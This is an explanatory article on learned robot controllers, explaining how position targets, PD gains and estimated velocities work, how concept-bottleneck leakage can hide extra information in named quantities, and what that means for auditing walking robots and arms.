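# Predicted joint positions and velocities inside learned robot controllers, and whether they make the controllers easier to audit

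## How learned robot controllers work and where physical quantities appear in them

A learned robot controller is a function, nearly always a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. Roboticists call this function a *policy*. Engineers choose the inputs, the outputs and a training procedure, and training sets the network's internal numbers. Even a small walking controller has a few hundred thousand of these numbers, none of them labeled.

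Older controllers for legged robots had separate modules that a person could inspect one at a time. One module estimated how the body was moving, and another used a physical model of the robot to plan forces and footsteps. A trained network doesn't need these separate modules. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) notes that estimating the body's state can become an implicit part of the policy. A robot can therefore trot without its software having a variable that stores its speed.

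A learned controller is harder to vouch for when its variables have no physical meaning, so designers often include some that do. For example, the policy outputs a target angle for the left knee, a side network estimates forward velocity, or a planner specifies where the hand should be in half a second. Each of these is a *named quantity*, a variable in a controller to which its designers give a physical meaning. Calling a controller interpretable because a person can read its named quantities requires further argument, since designers choose the names but training determines how the controller uses the quantities.

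### One control step of a walking robot

*GaitSpan* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains humanoid robots to walk, jog and run with a single policy, has a set-up typical enough to serve as an example. The policy receives a list of numbers fifty times a second. Most of them are *proprioception*, the robot's measurements of its own body: how fast the trunk is rotating, which way gravity points relative to the trunk, and the angle and speed of every joint. The list also includes the commanded velocity, a clock signal that marks the phase of the stride, and the policy's previous output. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, justifies including the previous output on the grounds that it carries information about the state of the motors that the joint sensors do not measure.

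A typical walking robot has a gyroscope to measure rotation but no sensor that directly measures how fast its body travels forward, so many designs estimate that speed.

The network outputs one number per joint. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (Atwi, Roux and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network for a humanoid made by Unitree. It takes 45 inputs and produces 12 outputs, one for each joint that walking requires. The software multiplies each output by 0.25 and adds the joint's angle in the normal standing pose to get the joint's target position. An output of zero therefore commands the standing angle, and an output of one commands an angle 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) away from it. *Reusing Locomotion Training Recipes Across Humanoids via Body-Aligned Virtual Joints* (2026) describes desired joint angles as the usual output of walking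 controllers trained by trial and error.

A motor cannot execute an angle, however. It needs a torque, a turning force, and a *PD controller* (short for proportional-derivative) supplies it. This is a fixed formula, one copy per joint, with nothing learned in it:

torque = Kp × (target position − measured position) − Kd × measured velocity

The constants Kp and Kd, the *gains*, set the joint's stiffness and damping. The first term acts like a spring stretched between the joint's actual angle and its target, and the second acts like a brake that grows stronger with the joint's speed. The general form of the law also compares the measured velocity with a target velocity, but designers usually set that target to zero, which Lin and colleagues call common practice. Atwi and colleagues describe the remaining velocity term as pure damping.

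Some joints are exceptions because a position target makes no sense for them. The engineers of the robot bicycle in *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) set Kp to zero only for the driven rear wheel and let the policy command its velocity. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper on the same machine, explains that a wheel's angle has no upper bound.

*Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (Ji, Mun and colleagues, 2022) sets Kp to 17 newton-metres per radian and Kd to 0.4 newton-metre-seconds per radian for the Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot. Suppose a knee is 0.2 radians short of its target and moving towards it at 2 radians per second. The spring term contributes 3.4 newton-metres and the damping term subtracts 0.8, so the motor receives a torque of 2.6 newton-metres. Many other combinations of target, joint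 position and speed would produce the same torque.

The PD controller also runs much faster than the policy, so the torque keeps changing while the policy's output stays the same. In *Fiatlux* it runs at 200 Hz, computes four torques for each target, and clips each torque to what the motor can deliver. On the physical robot bicycle it runs at 8,000 Hz. Ji and colleagues ran their policy at 100 Hz and the PD law at 40,000 Hz, or 400 torques per target.

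Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, conclude that the conversion from target to torque happens outside the policy and does not appear in its output, and that a target is correct only under the gains used in training. The same logged knee angle commands a different torque on a robot with stiffer gains.

### How the policy gets its numbers

Most walking policies are trained with *reinforcement learning*. The policy tries actions, a hand-written formula scores each moment with a *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase the expected sum of rewards. This takes so much trial and error that engineers train the network in simulation and then copy it to the robot. Lin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. Atwi and colleagues needed a conventional walking policy as a teacher for their network, and training that policy took on the order of 300 million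 control steps. At 50 control steps a second, this would have taken one physical robot more than two months of continuous operation.

The network learns what to use its outputs for only from the reward. Ji and colleagues rewarded the robot for matching the commanded velocity and penalised slipping feet, large torques, a tilted trunk and targets that changed abruptly from one step to the next. Neither their reward nor that of Lin and colleagues includes a term for a joint reaching its target angle. In both cases the designers call the number a "target", but training could settle on any use of it that increased the reward.

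*Imitation learning* trains a controller to copy an example rather than to maximise a reward. Atwi and colleagues recorded 50 episodes of their teacher policy and trained a second network, built from simulated spiking neurons, to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Copying alone fails when a small error puts the robot in a posture missing from the recordings. They therefore let the student control the robot, computed what the teacher would have done at each step, added those outputs to the training data, and repeated this for 14 rounds. The best student that used a biologically plausible learning rule stayed upright in every simulated trial, but on the real humanoid it always fell after walking for three to nine seconds. A student trained this way learns to output the teacher's joint targets, which keep whatever meaning they had in the teacher.

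Robot arms increasingly run on *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs, large networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Physical AI* as a way to connect visual and linguistic knowledge to a robot's outputs. According to Zhang and Deng, the output is also nearly always a position here, either joint angles or a gripper pose. One pass through the network takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, but the motors need a new target every 20 milliseconds. The model therefore outputs a *chunk*, a sequence of targets covering the next half second to two seconds, which the robot then follows. If something bumps the arm during a chunk, only the low-level controllers respond.

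### Where a named quantity can sit

For each kind of named quantity, it matters how information travels from the sensors to the motors and whether any of it can reach the action through a *bypass*, a path that skips the named quantity.

The wiring is simplest for an *output target*. The policy takes in sensor readings and outputs joint targets, which the PD controller converts into torque. The policy affects the motors only through these targets, but the torque also depends on the joint's position and velocity, which the PD controller reads directly.

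Some controllers compute an *estimated state* and pass it to the policy. Ji and colleagues trained an estimator network to predict the body's linear velocity, the height of each foot and the probability that each foot is touching the ground. The simulator provides the true values, so supervised learning can train the network to reduce the error in its estimates. They did this partly to make the state readable. Earlier designs compressed the history of sensor readings into vectors that nobody could interpret, and Ji and colleagues complained that other modules that needed state information could not use them.

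But the policy also receives the raw sensor readings, which include everything the estimator uses to predict velocity. These readings can therefore affect the action without passing through the velocity estimate. The same training that fits the policy to the estimator could in principle teach the policy to compute velocity itself, or to rely on something else altogether. In DreamWaQ, a later design that Pan, Wang and colleagues describe in *SleepWalking* (2026), the estimator gives the policy both a velocity and a set of unlabelled numbers that summarise the terrain, and these numbers can also affect the action.

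A *predicted motion* describes where the robot should be later, and the controller uses it to choose actions. In the humanoid system described in *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy receives a reference motion that gives joint angles, body velocity and body height for the next ten control steps. This reference comes from recorded human movement or a live operator. Other systems generate the motion themselves. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a vision-language-action model (VLA) for robot arms in which a planner generates *waypoints*, each consisting of a target arm configuration, a gripper state and a duration, and a separate action network fills in the movement between them.

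Both designs have a bypass, and a walking controller probably needs one. A humanoid that received only the reference, and no proprioception, could not react to a push. The arm's bypass carries more information, because the action network also receives the camera images and the instruction that the planner used. Xie and colleagues explain that this is a problem because the network is trained only to reproduce the demonstrated movement, and if the images are enough for that, it doesn't have to use the waypoint. The risk is greatest when each scene in the training data always has the same endpoint, because the waypoint then adds no information.

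Finally, a named quantity can exist as a *prediction made only in training*. Pan and colleagues gave their walking policy a memory, a hidden vector that summarises past sensor readings, and attached two branches to it. One branch produces the joint targets. The other predicts physical facts about the robot and the ground at the next step, and the error in those predictions helps shape the memory during training. Chen and colleagues did something similar with predictions of body velocity, contacts and limb positions. Neither system feeds the predictions to the branch that acts, so all the information that determines the action bypasses them. A builder could leave the extra branch running as a display, but errors in the display would not change how the robot walks.

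Pan and colleagues chose this arrangement because an explicit estimate in the control path can discard information that the policy needs, and its errors pass downstream. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but the designers' incentives may conflict with the auditor's, because the auditor would like the displayed estimate to be the one the controller uses to move the legs.

### The concept bottleneck

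The hope for readable controllers has a precedent outside robotics. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that grades arthritis from knee x-rays using concepts a radiologist would recognise. Its first part, g, takes the x-ray x and predicts ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. Its second part, f, predicts the grade from those findings. The whole model is f(g(x)), so the x-ray affects the grade only through the ten predicted values.

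Bottleneck models are attractive because a doctor can edit their intermediate values. If the model reports a bone spur that is really a smudge, she changes that one value and the model recalculates the grade. This design sacrificed little or no accuracy. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On a second task, identifying 200 bird species using 112 named attributes, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

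Koh and colleagues rule out two designs as concept bottleneck models, and both appear in robot controllers. In the first, the model predicts the concepts only as a side task in training, so changing them does not affect the answer. Pan and colleagues' walking policy works this way. In the second, the part of the model that produces the answer receives both the concepts and the raw input. Editing a concept then has some effect, but nobody can change one concept in isolation, because the raw input carries the same information. The Mini Cheetah's controller uses its velocity estimate in this way.

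*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that even without a side channel, a component that predicts a concept may encode other information too. For example, the value labelled "bone spur" can predict bone spurs well while its small variations also carry information about the patient's age. This is called *leakage*. The decision can also be hard to follow even when the concepts are readable. *ConceptTree* (2026), which applies concept bottlenecks to robot arms, argues that most such models apply a simple classifier to their concepts and leave the reasoning from concept to decision implicit.

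*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that builds concept bottlenecks into learning agents, acknowledges that such work makes grand promises of interpretability but rarely tests them in studies with human users.

### What an auditor would need to know

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines its subject as rigorous third-party verification of AI developers' claims, with deep access to information that outsiders normally lack. The paper is about AI companies rather than robots, but the core of its definition also applies to robot controllers. Here, an *audit* is an examination by someone who must judge the controller without relying on its builder's word. An audit may take place before the robot goes into service, while an operator watches it work, or after an accident, when an investigator has the logs and a broken machine.

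The usefulness of a builder's log of estimated forward velocity depends on three things that are easy to confuse: whether the quantity can be read, whether it is accurate, and whether the robot's behaviour depends on it.

If the designers built the variable into the controller, the software can simply record it. If they did not, the auditor can try a *probe*, a small model fitted afterwards to predict the variable from the network's hidden activity. Language model researchers made probes popular in the late 2010s, using them to look for syntactic categories or sentence length inside a network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that one still has to think hard about what can be concluded from the presence of information.

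Checking a prediction's accuracy means comparing it with the true value. A simulator provides that value, but on a real robot someone has to measure it independently, for example with motion-capture cameras. An output target is a command, so it has no true value to match. One can check whether the joint reached the target, but as the reward lists above show, training may never have rewarded it for doing so.

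Showing that a controller depends on a quantity is harder than reading that quantity accurately, because a probe can recover information that the rest of the network never uses. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) makes this point in contrasting probes with interventions, which are a more direct test. In an *intervention*, researchers change one variable inside a running controller, hold the rest fixed, and see what changes. Xie and colleagues did this with waypoints, keeping the images, the instruction, the arm's state and the random noise in the action network the same. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) applied the same method to the instructions given to a VLA, rerunning the model at matched moments and comparing the actions without executing them. Interventions can also detect whether a model routes information around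 its concepts, since such a model should respond less when someone corrects or corrupts them, according to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025).

A named quantity is *faithful* when the controller's behaviour depends on it in the way its name implies. For example, if an auditor raises a walking robot's estimated forward velocity well above the commanded one, a policy that uses the estimate as a velocity should slow the robot down. If the robot lifts its feet higher instead, the estimate affects its behaviour, but the policy is not using it as a velocity.

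An auditor who has to choose should probably care more about whether the controller uses an estimate than about how accurate the estimate is. A velocity estimate can be correct to the centimetre per second and still explain nothing about why the robot fell, if it has no influence on the legs. When a controller is known to act on the estimate, a large error at the moment of the fall may be the whole explanation.

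## What the mathematics says about a variable with a physical name

Some limits of named quantities follow from the formulas that define them. A robot's motion does not determine its joint targets, so nobody can interpret a target without knowing the gains. A prediction such as an estimated velocity can be accurate and still carry information unrelated to velocity.

### One motion, many targets

Solving the PD law for the target gives

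target = position + (torque + Kd × velocity) / Kp

Suppose a knee is at 0.40 radians and moving at 2 radians per second while its motor applies 5 newton-metres. With Kp = 20 and Kd = 0.5, the policy must have output a target of 0.40 + (5 + 1)/20 = 0.70 radians. With Kp = 100 and Kd = 2, it must have output 0.40 + (5 + 4)/100 = 0.49 radians. The knee has the same position, speed and torque in both cases, yet the targets differ by 12 degrees.

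When the gains are very high, the term divided by Kp is small and the target lies close to the joint's actual angle. When they are low, the target is mostly a way of commanding force. The Mini Cheetah's Kp is 17, so a knee holding a 5 newton-metre load still needs a target 0.29 radians (17 degrees) away from its actual angle. If the knee came to rest at that target, the torque would drop to zero and the leg would give way.

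The ambiguity disappears if the log also contains the gains and the joint's position and velocity, since anyone can then compute the torque that the PD law commanded. But when Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) looked at several large public datasets of robot-arm movements in *Tune to Learn*, they found that exact gains are rarely reported and had to infer the stiffness from how closely the joints followed their commands.

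In *End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion*, Sajja, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) used the inverted formula to train a network to control a four-legged robot. Its teacher was a conventional controller that plans with a physical model and outputs torques. They wanted the network to output joint positions, which they call a "structured and interpretable action space", so they converted each of the teacher's torques into the target that would have produced it. On the real robot, the network's outputs matched these targets with an R² score of 0.97 for trotting and 0.96 for walking, where 1 is a perfect match. But the targets are torques converted to angles, and different gains would have given different angles for the same trot. Stiff gains would also make a high score easier to get, because the target would be close to the measured angle, which the network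 receives as an input.

The two targets in the worked example are equivalent only for an instant, because a policy holds its target for about 20 milliseconds while the joint moves. If the knee kept its speed, it would travel 0.04 radians in that time. The torque would fall from 5 to 4.2 newton-metres with the soft gains, but to 1 newton-metre with the stiff ones. Different gains can therefore produce the same motion over a whole movement only if the targets are updated often enough.

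Before comparing how well policies learn under different gains, Bronars and colleagues tested how often the targets must be updated to reproduce the same movement. They recorded simulated arm movements under torque control at 500 Hz, computed the equivalent targets for a range of gains, and replayed them at lower rates. Down to 20 updates a second, about 90% of the replays still succeeded, and the mean squared error in joint position stayed below 0.001. Walking policies usually update faster than that, so the ambiguity arises in practice.

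### When the policy also chooses the stiffness

With fixed gains, each torque at a given position and velocity corresponds to exactly one target. If the policy also sets the gains, infinitely many pairs of gain and target can produce the same torque. In *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (2019), the network outputs both a desired position and a Kp for every joint, and Kd varies with the square root of Kp. Suppose Kd is 0.2 times the square root of Kp. For the knee above, a Kp of 25 with a target of 0.68 radians gives 5 newton-metres, and so does a Kp of 100 with a target of 0.49, or a Kp of 400 with a target of 0.43.

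These settings stop being interchangeable when something disturbs the knee. A bump that displaces it by 0.05 radians changes the torque by 1.25 newton-metres at the softest setting and by 20 at the stiffest. The 2019 paper therefore describes the gain as encoding the response to unforeseen events. If training includes pushes, the reward can favour one setting over another. Without pushes, the reward provides much less basis for choosing between them, and the policy may settle on one for no reason an auditor could reconstruct.

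Researchers still propose variable stiffness. Zhang and Deng, for example, want policies for robot arms to command a stiffness alongside the position. Many arms accept only positions, and for these they suggest letting a touch sensor shift the target during contact, so the motors receive a different target from the one the policy output. They describe an existing system, OmniTacTune, in which a small second network uses the touch signal to correct the gripper's target while a chunk of movement is under way. The corrections are scaled to 5–15% of the main policy's action, yet they raised success on contact-heavy tasks from 5–40% to 85–100%. A log of only the main policy's targets would omit these corrections.

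### Measuring what else a prediction carries

A predicted velocity doesn't have this problem, since it has a true value whatever the gains are. Its weakness is leakage, the information it carries beyond the velocity it is named for.

The definitions use *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which is the average amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Let c be the true value of a concept, ĉ the network's version of it, and y the final answer, which for a robot is the action. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds of leakage:

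- Task leakage: I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y). The network's version carries more information about the answer than the true value does.
- Leakage between concepts: I(ĉ₁; c₂) > I(c₁; c₂). The network's version of one concept carries more information about another concept than the true value does.

The comparison with the true value matters because physical quantities are correlated. A fast-moving robot's feet spend less time on the ground, so even a perfect velocity reading helps predict foot contact. A velocity estimate leaks information about contact only if it predicts contact better than the true velocity would.

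Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a conditional version:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H stands for the remaining uncertainty. The estimate compares two classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concepts and another that also uses the network's versions of them. If the second classifier does better, the network's versions must contain information about the answer that the true concepts lack. In tests on artificial data, the estimate mostly fell as the leakage was reduced, as it should. In a few small-scale runs it was negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, so small estimates should be read with caution.

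A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model on two leakage scores. One of them, the energy-based ECBM, scored 0.0017 and 0.0000, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for the ordinary concept bottleneck. It scored near zero because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A robot controller could pass a leakage test in the same way if it estimated velocity but didn't use the estimate to control the legs.

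### A velocity estimate that also encodes the terrain

This constructed example, which describes no real robot, shows how much can hide in an accurate estimate. Let

predicted velocity = true velocity + 0.01 × s

where velocities are in metres per second and s is +1 on stairs and −1 on flat ground. The estimate is never wrong by more than a centimetre per second, and an auditor who compared it with motion-capture data would probably be delighted. But a later layer that also receives the true velocity can subtract it, multiply the difference by 100 and recover s exactly.

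Suppose the robot spends half its time on stairs and moves at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre per second, whatever the terrain. The estimate alone then contains almost no information about the terrain, only 0.02 bits, because only values above 0.99 or below 0.01 identify it. Together with the true velocity, the estimate provides the full bit. If the action is whether to lift the feet high on stairs, Espinosa Zarlenga's inequality gives an excess of 0.02 bits, while the conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues gives 1 bit. The conditional measure is better here because the later layer also has the true velocity.

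Raising this estimate by 0.02 metres per second on flat ground would change s from −1 to +1 and make the robot lift its feet as if climbing stairs, so the estimate isn't faithful. Even replacing the estimate with the true velocity would set s to zero, a value the later layer has never received.

A real robot has no exact velocity to subtract. Suppose the later layer could estimate velocity from other sensors only to within a random error of 0.1 metres per second. In a single control step, the terrain signal would be too small to distinguish from that error. But if the errors were independent and the layer had a memory, averaging over 400 steps (eight seconds at 50 Hz) would let it identify the terrain about 98% of the time.

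### Why training permits leakage

Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective of concept bottleneck models. Training pushes the model to get the final answer right and each internal component z to predict its concept c. Learning to predict c makes z *sufficient*, meaning that it contains all the information about the concept. Nothing in the objective makes z *minimal*, meaning that it contains only that information, so z could even encode the entire input x and still satisfy the objective. If the concepts are not enough to determine the answer, training for the right answer favours leakage of other information into z.

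Models can also retain information that is irrelevant to their task. In one test, the task was to name an object's shape, and the viewing direction did not matter. A standard concept bottleneck still removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about that direction, beyond what the concepts explained.

Training the concept predictor separately, with no knowledge of the task, doesn't help much either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits to output the probability that a digit is a four and the probability that it is a five. They had removed every four and five from the data, so the true answer was always no. A second network then had to decide from these two probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. Guessing would have been right half the time, but the network was right 69% of the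 time. Each probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between, for example, "four" and "not four", and that distance varies with the shape of the digit.

A velocity estimate like the Mini Cheetah's can leak less information. Because it is trained to match the true velocity, it can leak only through its error. A perfect estimate would leak nothing, but every estimator has some error. If the estimate is slightly too high on stairs, for whatever reason, the error already carries information about the terrain, and a later layer may learn to use it.

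### Removing the extra information

The simplest remedy is to use *hard* concepts, which are yes-or-no labels instead of probabilities. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were deliberately made uninformative. With probabilities the model was highly accurate, which could only be due to leakage. With hard labels its accuracy fell to about 0.5, as expected from uninformative concepts. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even hard concepts leak when there are enough of them, because a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no labels can together describe much of the input.

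The nearest equivalent for a physical quantity is rounding. Rounding the constructed velocity estimate to the nearest 0.1 metres per second hides the terrain in four steps out of five. In the remaining steps, the true velocity lies within 0.01 metres per second of a rounding boundary, so the terrain determines which way the estimate is rounded. Rounding also removes most of the estimate's precision.

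Almudévar and colleagues propose *minimal* representations instead. They add a penalty for I(z; x | c), the information that a component z carries about the input x beyond its concept c. A small extra network predicts z from the true concept, and training penalises the gap between that prediction and the actual z. For a continuous concept, the penalty pulls z towards three times the true value, and the method adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the constructed example, the terrain signal would shrink to 0.03, making it almost undetectable against that noise. The noise would also blur the velocity by about a third of a metre per second. Whether a walking robot could tolerate that is unknown, since they tested the method only on image classification.

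In those experiments, reducing leakage also reduced accuracy. On MPI3D, a set of artificial images, the task was again to name an object's shape from concepts that carried little information about shape. A standard bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time. With the strongest penalty, measured leakage fell to zero and accuracy fell to 24.9%, so nearly all of the original success had come from leaked information. On photographs of birds, the same penalty reduced accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5% and removed only about a third of the measured leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against the method, because that accuracy never came from the concepts.

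### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this gets the priorities wrong. Almost every real set of concepts is *incomplete*, meaning the input contains information about the answer that the concepts lack (formally, I(y; x | c) > 0). Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez had already identified an insufficient concept set as a cause of leakage in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A model that sees only pure concepts from an incomplete set cannot perform well, however long it trains. The missing information has to reach the output by some other route, and if the designer blocks it, the model will be readable but will perform too poorly for anyone to use.

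This argument applies fairly strongly to robots, because forward velocity, foot height and foot contact leave out the slope ahead, a loose payload and a worn motor. A policy that received only those three variables would be easy to interpret, but the robot would fall often.

His test used the bird-identification task of Koh and colleagues, with only 22 of its 112 attributes as concepts. A model without a side channel identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers identified 73.3%, and it predicted the concepts almost as well as the first model did. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such a side channel as a form of leakage. When he supplied true concept values, the leaky model improved further and became more accurate than the model without a side channel was with all 22 values correct.

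The leaky model also seemed to use its concepts in much the same way as the pure model. For each species, he listed the five inputs that the final layer weighted most heavily. The leaky and pure models' lists shared 4.31 inputs on average, compared with 4.45 for two pure models trained from different random starts. He asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the pure one does. Even if its concepts only partly explain its decisions, that is arguably more useful than a full explanation of worse decisions.

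He calls leakage *benign* when it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the extra channel to contain everything relevant to the answer that the concepts lack. Localization requires the information about each concept to sit in the part of the representation that a person would edit. The constructed velocity estimate is a bad design by this standard because the terrain signal sits inside the number that an auditor would overwrite. The walking controller DreamWaQ has a better layout, since it passes on separate unlabelled numbers along with its velocity estimate. But layout alone isn't enough. The leaky bird model behaved well only because its training also penalized the error in the final answer after every concept had been set to its true value. Without that penalty, the overlap with the pure model fell from 4.31 to 2.01.

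A few months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. They construct cases where localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired, yet correcting a concept makes the final answer worse by an arbitrarily large amount. This can happen because the later part of the model comes to depend on the usual combination of concept values and extra information, including any errors. For example, a velocity estimate might always read low on stairs, and the policy might learn to compensate whenever the extra channel indicates stairs. If someone then corrected the estimate, the policy would still compensate for the old error.

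They also measured how often this happens when a person corrects concepts one at a time, again on bird photographs. The models had 50 concepts and a side channel, and their training included Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term. Correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the sampled orders of correction, the model at some point did worse than with no correction. The harm was usually small, and adding a training term that penalises harmful steps reduced the figure to 51.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. The result still matters to an auditor because interventions on a controller are partial corrections of the same kind.

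### From what a network could do to what it does

The defence rebuts the demand that every named quantity carry only the information its name describes. But the theorems on both sides are about what a network could do, so they don't show whether a particular controller leaks other information or whether one that does is safe to read.

Training may never produce these behaviors. The inverted PD law allows a policy to output the angle that each joint is about to reach, and a designer can add a reward for doing so. The information theory doesn't imply that a walking robot must encode the terrain in the second decimal place of its velocity. A policy that receives the raw sensor readings has little use for such encoding, since it can detect stairs from the readings directly. The training pressure to encode extra information should be strongest in a controller whose designers have closed every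 other path for it, which is unfortunately the design that looks most trustworthy on paper. The measurements so far come from birds, digits and artificial data, and only experiments on trained robot controllers can settle how they use their targets and estimates.

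## Experiments that train policies to output joint positions

A designer who labels an output "desired position" can check the label by running the robot and comparing the output with the joints' actual positions. Viereck, Kozolinsky and colleagues (2017) did this in *Learning a Structured Neural Network Policy for a Hopping Task*, using a one-legged robot with a hip and a knee, whose body can only move up and down. An optimisation method found good hopping motions from two starting positions, and a small network learned to copy the resulting controllers. At every step the network outputs desired positions, gains and a *feedforward torque* (a torque the motor applies regardless of the position error), and the motor command combines all three.

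For the check, Viereck and colleagues simulated a hop and lowered the floor by 20 centimetres, a full leg length, after 0.3 seconds. The joints followed the desired positions closely, with a slight delay. The gains dropped at impact, which softened the landing, and rose again for the next jump. They point out that the outputs need not have been meaningful, since different combinations of the three outputs can produce the same torque.

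This evidence is thin because it comes from one simulated run and a graph that the reader judges by eye. The network also learned from a teacher whose outputs already had these meanings. The team could not get a similar network to work when they tried to train it by reinforcement learning. A network can evidently learn the meaning of a target from a teacher, but it was still unknown whether a reward alone would produce a meaningful target.

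### A reward for reachable targets

*Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (Miroslav Bogdanovic, Majid Khadiv and Ludovic Righetti, 2019) studied that question using another one-legged hopper. It compared policies that output a torque, policies that output a position target under fixed gains, and policies that output a position target and a stiffness for each joint. The policies were rewarded mainly for height and penalised for hard impacts and jerky torques. The ground rose or sank by up to 5 centimetres during training, so the policies could not rely on landing at a known moment.

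The policies that output torque never learned to hop. Bogdanovic and colleagues trained the fixed-gain and variable-gain policies 100 times each, giving the fixed-gain policies the stiffness that had worked best (Kp = 5). More of the variable-gain runs succeeded, and they learned faster. The best of them scored higher than any fixed-gain run. Variable-gain policies also performed better on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to trace circles on a table while pressing on it with a constant force. The difference was clearest when the height of the table varied.

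But the variable-gain hopper used its position output in an odd way. During push-off the targets lay far from the path that the leg actually took. Nothing in the reward favoured a near target with a stiff gain over an equivalent distant one with a soft gain, so they added a term that did:

tracking reward = −k × (target now − position at the next step)²

Here k is a constant that sets how much the term counts, and the squares are summed over the joints. The tracking reward compares each joint's target with the position it reaches by the next step. Penalising the distance between the target and the joint's *current* position would discourage movement, because a moving joint's target normally differs from its current position. For example, suppose a knee at 0.40 radians receives a target of 0.45. If it reaches 0.45 by the next step, the tracking reward applies no penalty, while the alternative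 would penalise the full 0.05 difference. If the knee reaches only 0.43, the tracking reward penalises the remaining 0.02.

With the new reward term, the variable-gain policy's targets stayed close to the leg's real path. Its gains also became readable, dropping to their minimum just before landing and then spiking to produce the push-off. The fixed-gain policy's targets hardly changed. With fixed gains, the gap between target and joint produces the contact force, so a reward cannot remove the gap without also removing the force.

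Bogdanovic and colleagues report that the best policies of both kinds still hopped with "similar performance". They give no scores for the comparison, and the statement covers only the best runs, so the term could have made good policies harder to find. Their main aim was to stop the targets from fluctuating at high frequency, which can shake a real robot, rather than to make them readable. On the physical hopper, one variable-gain policy and five fixed-gain policies all jumped at the first attempt, and the variable-gain policy jumped highest.

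A less prominent result in the same paper may matter more to an auditor. When the control law included a feedforward torque fully separate from the feedback terms, the policy relied almost entirely on one term. The paper concludes that when several combinations of outputs produce the same behaviour, training has to favour one of them, or the terms lose their physical meaning.

### Position targets on walking robots

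Most designers choose position targets because policies learn well with them. Ha and colleagues trace this choice partly to a 2017 comparison by Peng and van de Panne, in which simulated characters learned best with position targets. Later comparisons are more mixed. *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2022) describes a simulation study in which policies with position targets learned faster at first but could end up with lower-reward behaviour. *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (2019) reports that variable gains helped a robot arm wipe a surface but weren't needed for following a path through the air or opening a door. These studies measure how well the robot learns its task, not whether its joints reach their targets.

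People who build walking robots often say that the joint positions their policies output are not positions the joints will reach. Ha and colleagues write that the target position is "never achieved during the motion" and regard these policies as a form of torque control. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the targets to the far ends of elastic strings that pull on the joints. In *BeyondMimic* (2025), a system for teaching humanoids to imitate human motion, the outputs at low gains are "not intended as desired position targets", only as intermediate values for generating torque. The system deliberately doesn't clip them to the joints' range, so its log could contain a knee angle that the knee cannot reach even when the controller is working correctly.

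Published figures for the gap between target and achieved angle on walking robots seem scarce. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) trained the Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate recorded human motion, but they measured joint errors against the recorded motion, not the policy's targets. In their setup, the hip joint that swings the thigh forward has a Kp of about 40, and one unit of policy output moves its target by 0.548 radians, a scale they chose so that one unit corresponds to a quarter of the motor's maximum torque. To get full torque from this joint at rest, the policy must therefore set the target 2.2 radians (126 degrees) from the joint's actual angle.

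They also trained a stiffer version, with a Kp of 100 at the same joint. Over 1,024 test motions, the two versions followed the recordings about equally well, with average joint errors of 0.377 radians for the softer version and 0.364 for the stiffer one. The stiffer version's peak torques were 13% higher. Because their gains differ, two such robots can log quite different targets while performing the same dance about equally well.

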